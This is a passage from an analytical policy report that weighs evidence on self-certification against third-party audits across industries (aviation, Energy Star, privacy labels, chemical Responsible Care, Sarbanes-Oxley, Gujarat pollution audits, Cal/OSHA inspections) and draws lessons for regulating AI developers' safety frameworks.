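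The FAA justifies the wider category by arguing that a successful safety record since 2004 "validates" the original certification requirements. This record deserves some weight, since it is the best evidence in any of these cases that self-declaration can work tolerably well. But it does not isolate the effect of the declarations, because FAA inspectors were also auditing manufacturers for most of that period, and accidents depend on pilots and weather as well as on whether an aircraft meets a standard. A good record for two-seat aircraft also does not establish that the same system will work for larger and more complicated ones.

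One exception is the Zodiac CH 601XL, a light-sport design. The FAA's safety documents include a special review of it, carried out after several structural failures in flight. Regulators get this kind of feedback much sooner in aviation than they do for safeguards against rare disasters, because structural failures in flight are hard to overlook.

### Energy Star labels

Two results from Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, seem to contradict each other. At the time, manufacturers of most products reported their own test results and then put the label on.

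In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *Energy Star Program*, an account of an undercover test. Its investigators set up four fake companies and submitted 20 invented products. The programme accepted 15, rejected two and did not respond to the other three. The accepted products included a petrol-powered alarm clock and a "room air cleaner" that was a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

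A few months earlier, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tested 60 real products that carried the label. *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reported that 59 of them met the programme's requirements.

The two investigations measured different things. GAO estimated that the programme would accept 75% of false applications. The EPA's inspector general estimated that 1 in 60 labelled products, or 1.7%, was substandard. Both estimates can be true if very few applicants lie. If the programme accepted every good product and 75% of bad ones, a failure rate of 1.7% among labelled products would mean that only about 2% of applications were for bad products.

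The programme would have stopped hardly anyone from making false claims, so the manufacturers must have been honest for their own reasons. Unlike the companies GAO invented, real manufacturers had brands to protect, and a competitor could buy one of their refrigerators and measure its electricity use. Economic theory predicts fairly accurate claims under these conditions, but few of the claims in an AI framework are made under them.

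The 1.7% failure rate is imprecise, because one failure in 60 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% even if the sample were random. The inspector general also found that some products without the label performed as well as those with it. In those cases the label was accurate but did little to help shoppers find a better product.

The government responded to GAO's embarrassing result rather than the inspector general's reassuring one. Since 2011, a product has been able to carry the label only after an accredited laboratory tests it and an outside body certifies it. The certifiers must also retest a share of the models every year. Because the measured failure rate was so low, the change probably prevented few bad labels at first, but it protected the label against companies that might have read about the alarm clock and tried something similar.

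### Privacy promises

#### The Safe Harbor list

From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union by declaring that they followed the seven privacy principles of the US-EU Safe Harbor. They added themselves to a list kept by the US Department of Commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against companies that broke their promises.

The consultancy Galexia examined the whole list for *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), so selection could not bias the result. The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 remained after Galexia removed duplicates and lapsed members. It then checked whether these companies met basic, publicly visible requirements, such as having a public privacy policy and offering people an independent and affordable way to resolve disputes. Only 348 passed, so 69% failed. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites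 to be members.

Galexia did not examine any company's internal practices, so it could not tell whether the 348 companies handled data properly. This arguably makes its result more worrying, because the failures it found were the easiest to detect. Finding them took only public documents and very little effort, yet some of the false claims of membership had stood for years. Publishing a claim lets outsiders check it, but someone still has to do the checking. Errors this simple should be rarer among the few closely watched AI developers.

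In 2009 the FTC brought its first cases against companies that had falsely claimed to be current members of the US-EU Safe Harbor, a data privacy program. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of concerns about American government surveillance. Its successors have also let companies certify themselves.

#### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a label stating what data their apps collect. The label includes a notice that Apple has not verified the information.

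In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 1,759 apps from the UK version of Apple's store with the apps' behaviour. They searched each app's code for tracking software and recorded the data the app sent when they first opened it. About 22% of the apps declared that they collected no data. Of these, 80% contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as they started.

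A library in an app's code may never run, so the 80% overstates the problem. The 69% is better evidence, though not proof that the label was false in every case. Apple doesn't count data as "collected" if a company uses it only to answer a request and then discards it, and an outsider watching the traffic can't see what happens to the data afterwards. The test also recorded only the first launch, so it would have missed an app that sent data only after the user logged in.

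In *See No Evil* (2023), Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared Google's equivalent labels for 40 of the most popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. It found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Because the labels and policies are both company statements, the comparison could show that they conflicted but not which was wrong.

Many developers probably made honest mistakes. Apps often include software from advertising and analytics companies, and a small developer may not know everything it does. Apple has since required makers of widely used components to supply a file describing the data those components collect, which helps developers fill in the label correctly. Like the remedy for light-sport aircraft, this one is designed for people who want to declare the truth but need help finding it.

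### Electrical goods and suspicious targets

A manufacturer can put the CE mark on most household electrical goods and sell them in Europe after declaring, without any outside check, that they meet the EU's safety requirements. The International Federation of Inspection Agencies, a trade association for testing companies, tested goods on sale between 2014 and 2016. It reported dangerous faults in about 17% of the self-declared products and in fewer than 1% of those certified by an independent body.

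The association's members sell those certificates, so they had an interest in the result. That interest matters more for the choice of products than for the measurements, because a laboratory can show that a wire overheats whoever is paying. A tester who wants a high failure rate can get one honestly by buying the cheapest unbranded chargers available. Certified products may also come from more careful manufacturers in the first place.

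Public authorities also choose suspicious products to test, for the better reason that they want to remove dangerous goods from the market without wasting money on safe ones. This can greatly raise the failure rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are substandard, and an experienced inspector finds 80% of the substandard products suspicious, but also 10% of the good ones. Testing only the suspicious products would give a failure rate of about 30% (40 of 135), compared with 5% for all 1,000.

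| Products tested | Substandard | Good | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Only those that look suspicious | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The inspector has done well to find 40 of the 50 bad products with only 135 tests, but the 30% failure rate among tested products is six times the rate in the whole market. Fraud cases against defence contractors are also a poor guide to how common fraud is, because they usually start with a tip. A random sample gives a better estimate, and a complete count such as Galexia's avoids the problem.

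Even an accurate failure rate does not measure harm. Defence contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, but the inspector general's audit did not establish how many the missing controls would have prevented. A contractor can meet every requirement and still lose data to a skilled attacker, or keep no visitor log and never have an intruder. Failures also differ in seriousness. A refrigerator that misses its energy target adds a little to the electricity bill, while a single unprotected login might expose the design of a weapon. Estimating the harm would require following conforming and non-conforming companies over time and comparing their outcomes.

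## Studies comparing firms with and without outside checks

Researchers have compared firms with and without outside checks most thoroughly in the American chemical industry. For about 15 years, its trade association relied largely on members' own word that they followed its safety and environmental code, then made outside certification compulsory. Other studies cover company accounts, certified workplaces and toys. In almost all of them, the companies with an outside check also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the check, which makes the results hard to interpret.

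Suppose half of all chemical plants are careful and have two serious accidents a year per 100 plants, while the careless half have six. A voluntary safety programme attracts four-fifths of the careful plants and one-fifth of the careless ones, and changes nothing at any of them. Members will have 2.8 accidents per 100 plants and non-members 5.2, so anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the programme had cut accidents by almost half. This problem, which statisticians call selection, can also make a useful programme look harmful if companies with bad records join to repair their reputations.

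Selection matters less to someone who only wants to know which plants are riskier. In this example, membership is a sign of a safer plant, so it should lower an outsider's estimate of the risk even though the programme has made no plant safer. But a legislator deciding whether to make the programme compulsory needs to know whether it improves safety. Only random assignment removes selection altogether, and these studies used statistical substitutes for it.

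### Responsible Care without certification

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care code in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

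Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. It required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

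An SB 53 framework works in a similar way, although California does at least threaten a fine for false statements.

#### Pollution

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, so they could measure how much dirtier or cleaner a plant was than similar plants.

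Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. Membership was therefore weak evidence that a company polluted more, although the public might reasonably have assumed the opposite.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. To account for selection, King and Lenox then used fixed effects, which removes any lasting difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself at other times. The gap remained but was no longer statistically significant. This estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the code did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

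The result was clearer when King and Lenox included the years before the code existed. In one fixed-effects estimate, non-members cut their emissions about 12 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members sped up by only about one point. The researchers suggest that the code may have helped most at non-member companies, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. They also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more fully at the start. In that case, members would have seemed dirtier than they were, and their slower progress might mean only that they had less left to clean up.

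Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger dataset than King and Lenox and dealt with selection more directly. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticizes King and Lenox for, among other things, estimating plants' size in some years from the plants' own reports of changes in output. These reports were unreliable because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

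To deal with selection, they looked for something that would push a company to join the programme but would not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Economists call this an instrumental variable. The draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs it less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure should not change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If plants like the one in Louisiana become dirtier or cleaner when pressure elsewhere has led their owner to join, the programme is probably the cause. The method would fail if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

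Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

That figure, and even whether pollution increased at all, depends on choices about data and method. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the average effect was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. But no version of the research shows a meaningful average reduction among members. It is also unclear why a code against pollution would increase it. One theory is that membership reduced the pressure companies faced from regulators and campaigners.

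#### Accidents

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The study counted only accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital, which employers had to report to the government.

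In the raw figures, however, members have more accidents than non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation of the same research, reports 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The favourable result comes from the correction for selection. According to the model, members' plants were so dangerous to begin with that they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' actual rate.

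This could be true, since large and hazardous plants were more likely to belong, but it is a lot to infer from a model. The instrument was the share of a firm's pollution that came from hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules required the firm to cut anyway. The sample had only 304 accidents, and the main effect was significant only at the 10% level, a looser threshold than researchers usually prefer. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

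Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares each member's plant with outside plants that look similar on measured characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30% relative to the members' actual rate. That would still be a considerable reduction for a code that nobody outside the industry enforced. Matching can't correct for differences that the researchers did not measure, so neither estimate is conclusive.

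#### Why one code could have opposite effects

The economists' explanation is that members had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. A company that has fewer explosions pays less for insurance and lawsuits. Managers can often prevent accidents by giving safety more attention and reorganising the work, and employees have good reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Responsible Care got executives to focus on safety by making them sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings.

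Cutting pollution often means redesigning a production process or buying expensive equipment. The law allowed many of the emissions, and most of the damage fell on other people, so a company that ignored this part of the code saved money and could still use the programme's reputation.

If this is right, an unchecked promise works best where the company would benefit from keeping it. An AI developer has strong reasons of its own to stop competitors from stealing its model weights, but weaker ones to spend heavily on preventing a customer from harming strangers. The chemical evidence would then support trusting a developer's claims about security somewhat more than its claims about misuse, even if both cite equally respectable standards.

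The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation, which was what the industry most wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, an accident at one firm did more harm to the others. This spillover shrank once the industry had set up Responsible Care. The code may have deserved some of this credit because of its effect on accidents. On pollution, however, members' reputations were better protected even though their performance had not improved, which is what critics of unaudited AI frameworks fear.

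### Responsible Care after certification became compulsory

By 2002 the association had several reasons to change the programme. Government regulation had caught up with it, and only 25% of the code exceeded legal requirements, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Academic criticism may have helped too. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article by King published by the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. When Lenox discussed the findings in 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

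From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditing firms to examine their headquarters and some of their plants. All members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The American Chemistry Council now uses the words "Don't just take our word for it" to introduce these audits to the public.

Certification became compulsory for every member at about the same time, which gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure its effect. They could compare how members' plants changed with how other chemical plants changed over the same years, a method known as difference-in-differences. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the groups and of anything that affected the whole industry equally.

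*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from firms with and without outside checks between 1996 and 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect of certification, and the result held under several different assumptions.

In percentage terms, certified plants cut emissions no more than the rest. A less careful analysis could easily have mistaken the change in absolute emissions for success. In a draft of the study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that the gap in average emissions between members' plants and the others narrowed by about 58,000 pounds after certification. But emissions were falling everywhere, and members had started from a higher level. If one plant goes from 200 tons to 100 and another from 100 to 50, the gap halves even though both cut their emissions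 by half. The draft has some signs that members did better than the others in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have had a slow effect that the study ended too soon to measure.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied accidents over the same period in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and also found no significant effect. Their sample had 10,315 observations, each covering one plant for one year. If serious accidents were about as common as in the earlier accident study, the sample would have included only about 130, split between members and non-members and between the years before and after certification. With so few accidents in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

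*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), a draft of this work, also re-examined the effect of membership itself and found no significant reduction in accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the early benefit had worn off or other companies had caught up. If members had already made the easy safety improvements, certifiers would have had little left to add.

| Outcome | Years | Sample | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
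|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, effect of membership | 1987–1996 | About 1,500 firms | No faster improvement, possibly slower | Few firms joined or left, and output data were poor |
| Pollution, effect of membership | 1988–2001 | 3,278 plants | 15.9% more pollution | An earlier version found no significant average effect |
| Serious accidents, effect of membership | 1988–2001 | 2,963 plants | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants | The size depends heavily on the correction for selection |
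| Pollution, effect of certification | 1996–2010 | 821 plants | None discernible | Only a few years of data after certification |
| Serious accidents, effect of certification | 1996–2010 | 1,136 plants | None discernible | Probably too few accidents to detect a moderate effect |

These results are disappointing for supporters of third-party audits, who might have expected an outside check to fix a programme that had failed on pollution. The probable reason is that, as Vidovic and colleagues explain, a certificate required a company to have a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not to meet any particular level of emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the Illinois audits of AI developers have much the same limitation.

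King did not think outside checks were enough. In the Tuck School of Business article, he writes that successful programmes often use third parties but also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety institute, which could take its findings to a government regulator with the power to close a plant. A chemical company that lost its certificate faced, at worst, expulsion from a trade association.

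### Who finds the weaknesses in financial controls

Outside checks have a better record in company accounting, where auditors have more power and the law has divided companies into two groups. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of every public company to judge each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments.

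Managers usually judge their controls against a framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations. The framework is a consensus document that leaves a good deal to judgment, such as how serious a weakness is, so it somewhat resembles NIST's AI framework. Larger companies must also have their auditor test the controls and give a separate opinion, known as an attestation. Smaller companies are exempt, so many companies certify themselves against much the same criteria that auditors apply to others.

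#### Managers and auditors looking at the same controls

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used audit firms' records to see who had found each weakness in companies' internal controls (*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, 2011). Auditors had found about three-quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed, mostly by testing the controls. Managers also tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than auditors did.

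This is some of the most direct evidence that outside checks find problems self-assessments miss. Managers and auditors examined the same company, so differences between firms can't explain the result. But the three-quarters figure probably overstates the auditors' contribution. It leaves out problems that managers found and fixed early, and managers may search less hard when they know an auditor is coming. It is also unknown how many weaknesses both missed.

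#### Companies without an attestation

GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) examined 6,436 cases between 2005 and 2011 in which companies restated their accounts, meaning they corrected figures they had already published. In most years, the percentage of companies that restated was higher among those exempt from attestation than among those with an attestation.

The gap may not have been very wide. Exempt companies made up about 62% of those that restated over the whole period and about 61% of all public companies in 2010, though these shares are not strictly comparable because companies enter and leave the market.

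Restatements are also an awkward measure because good controls reduce them by preventing errors, while good auditors increase them by finding old errors. A company with poor, untested controls might have a clean record only because nobody has noticed its errors. Exempt companies are smaller by definition and have fewer accountants, so they would probably make more mistakes even if the law treated all companies alike.

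GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) sampled companies that had restated their accounts. Of those exempt from attestation, 41 of 56 (73%) had admitted to ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59%) with an attestation. In groups of this size, that difference could easily arise by chance. GAO also warns that its sample does not represent all companies.

#### Whether the audits are worth their cost

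Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They calculated this by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018).

However, some exempt companies reported that their controls were effective when they were not. Ge and colleagues estimated that these companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they failed to fix the problems, nearly twice the saving in fees. They also found that the misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. The two figures can't be added as if they were the same kind of loss, because when a share price stays too high, buyers overpay but sellers gain.

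These estimates depend on the researchers' inferences about which companies had misreported, because no auditor had given an opinion on their controls. Companies that hide weak controls may also perform badly for other reasons. The finding about who gained and who lost is probably more reliable than the exact totals. Every exempt company saved a little money, while the losses fell on shareholders in a minority of them. Most managers could therefore truthfully say that their own company had gained from the exemption, even if total losses exceeded total savings.

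Journal of Accountancy reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, found in 2011 that the cost of an attestation had fallen after reforms in 2007. GAO calculated that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from attestation, and then generally levelled off. The increase doesn't include the time a company's own staff spend helping the auditors.

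An expense of $219,000 a year is serious for a company with little revenue but minor for a frontier AI developer, although a competent audit of safeguards against biological weapons might cost far more than an audit of payment approvals. Financial auditors can also compare a company's records with bank statements, they work to detailed auditing standards, and a national board inspects their work. AI auditors have much less to rely on, so the results from financial audits are better evidence that outsiders can find what managers miss than that they would do so at an AI company now.

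### Certified management systems

Responsible Care's certification was modeled on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Several studies of ISO 14001 found that certified sites improved, so it is puzzling that Responsible Care's certification did not reduce emissions.

Some of that research is weak. Vidovic and colleagues point out that early studies relied on surveys asking managers whether certification had helped, when those managers had probably chosen to seek it. One study had no uncertified companies for comparison. Vidovic and colleagues also describe two more systematic studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), which followed certified and uncertified facilities over time. Both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more. King and colleagues (2005) found that certification indicated that a company was working on its management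 system but did not correlate with lower emissions.

Part of the difference may arise because sites choose whether to seek certification. A site that seeks an ISO 14001 certificate may have a new manager who cares about pollution, or a customer who has started asking about it. Its emissions might have fallen even without the certificate. Researchers can match sites on size and past pollution, but not easily on managers' intentions. When Responsible Care made certification compulsory, it also covered unenthusiastic members, and the average benefit disappeared. An AI developer that volunteers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may likewise be more careful than one that doesn't, but legislators could not expect a compulsory certificate to make every developer equally careful.

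#### Safer workplaces

In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certifiers' records with official American injury data to measure selection and improvement separately under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety. Workplaces that obtained certificates already had better safety records. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20% compared with similar workplaces.

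A customer who uses the certificate to choose a safer supplier can benefit from both effects. Only the 20% might be due to certification, but that is substantial for a standard that sets no maximum injury rate. However, these workplaces chose to apply, and some may have introduced other safety measures at the same time. Injuries also give managers quick feedback, unlike rare catastrophes.

#### Certificates without much behind them

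A facility can also hold a genuine certificate but implement the standard poorly. Aravind and Christmann, in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), studied how thoroughly facilities with ISO 14001 certificates had put the standard into practice. The quality varied a good deal, and facilities that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly.

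Both groups had passed an outside audit, so the auditors had failed to distinguish the companies that used their procedures every day from those that mainly prepared for the inspection, and a buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't tell them apart either. The study is limited because it relies partly on what facilities reported about their own practices, and because good managers may be better at both using a standard and controlling pollution.

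#### Comparing programmes with and without certification

*Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) is a meta-analysis of studies covering about 30,000 firms. Overall, companies that stayed out of voluntary programmes improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than those that joined. Where participants only monitored themselves, the companies outside did 24% better.

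The meta-analysis is weaker support for outside certification than it looks, although its result fits the theory of voluntary clubs. It covers only nine studies of a handful of programmes. Participants in a self-monitored programme differ from companies with ISO 14001 certificates in many ways besides the audit, including their industry, their size and what they had promised to do. A large number of firms makes an estimate precise but doesn't remove the bias these differences can cause. The weaknesses of the individual studies also affect the combined result, and researchers have since used better methods to study some of the same programmes.

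Darnall and Sides give good reason to expect little from self-monitoring, but weaker reason to think certification would fix the problem. The later Responsible Care studies are a better test of certification because the same programme moved from self-monitoring to certification, and they found no improvement.

### Toy recalls

In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008, which required independent laboratories to test children's products before sale. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, toy recalls then fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 50 in 2009, 46 in 2010 and 34 in 2011.

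Most of the 80% fall in recalls over three years came too early for the new tests to explain. Laboratory testing for lead in paint and for small parts began between late 2008 and early 2009. The commission postponed enforcement of many other testing requirements, including most of those in the general toy safety standard, until the end of 2011. By then recalls had dropped by more than two-thirds.

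The 2008 starting figure was also unusual because it followed a scandal, when regulators and retailers were looking hard for dangerous toys and clearing out old stock. Recalls would probably have fallen from that peak whatever Congress had done. Besides requiring tests, the act lowered the legal limits for lead, made a previously voluntary toy standard compulsory and raised the penalties for breaking the rules. Big retailers were tightening their own requirements at the same time.

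The number of recalls depends both on how many dangerous toys are on sale and on how hard anyone looks for them. A better study would compare toys that were required to have laboratory tests early with toys that were required to have them later, and would buy random samples of both to see how many were unsafe. Without such a comparison, the drop in recalls could mean that the tests worked very well or that they made almost no difference.

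## Randomised trials of inspectors and auditors

Random assignment removes selection bias, because a lottery is as likely to pick a careless company for inspection as a careful one. If inspected companies later differ from the rest by more than chance would explain, the inspection caused the difference. Researchers have used lotteries to study pollution auditors in India, safety inspectors in California and environmental inspectors in Norway.

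### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing a false report.

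*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless reports that the board, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

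The researchers worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
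- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants too.

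#### How far the audits were from the truth

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The re-measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, when only 19% were. They seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but high enough not to look suspicious. They reported such numbers even for some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring the real one.

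A pass from these auditors was almost no evidence that a plant met the particulate limit, and gave the board about as much information as self-certification would have. Only 41% of the plants met the limit, but auditors passed 93%, so a pass raised the probability that a plant met it from 41% to 44% at most.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Assigned auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, when the true share was 14%.

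Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The reform therefore gave Gujarat's existing auditors a stronger incentive to report honestly, rather than merely attracting more honest auditors.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The exact size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.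 Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. These plants risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

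The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract business even with some re-checking. Without re-checking, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

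In a blog post, gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline and doubted that anyone needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better. The criticism is fair about the size of the effect, since audits that sell for less than they cost to perform leave a lot of room for improvement. But it is ordinary for the audited company to hire its auditor directly. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked otherwise, and Illinois has since chosen the same arrangement for AI.

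Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice. India's national audit rules of 2025 forbid financial ties between auditors and the industries they audit but leave auditors' payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

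#### More information without more enforcement

Information alone had less success in another Gujarat trial. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the state's pollution board doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that inspections the board targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

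A later trial around Surat installed devices that sent emissions readings to the board continuously. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports that the trial found no short-term effect on emissions. But when half of 344 factories with such devices joined a market in pollution permits, which put a price on their emissions, those emissions fell by 20 to 30% relative to the other factories', according to J-PAL.

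### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones. They matched each inspected workplace to one in the same industry and part of the state, choosing the closest in size if there were several.

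The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because companies' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often tell a company to keep better records, so its recorded injuries may rise even as the workplace gets safer.

Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) added that the reduction seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

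The inspections did no detectable harm to business. Estimated employment was 2.7% higher at inspected firms, payroll 0.5% higher and sales 0.2% higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A large loss of jobs is unlikely, because the plausible range for employment runs from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. The range for sales is wider, from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study could have missed a substantial loss of sales.

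The study was a little weaker than a clinical trial, to which Levine compared it, because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the names. They therefore couldn't compare firms drawn in the lottery with firms that were not. For that reason, the US Department of Labor classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the evidence "moderate". It accepted that the inspected firms and the comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

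The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with a proper lottery and 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being selected reduced serious injuries by 3%, just short of statistical significance. The study again found no detectable effect on business. Some selected workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not selected were inspected within three years, so the comparison probably understates the effect of an inspection. The published version, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

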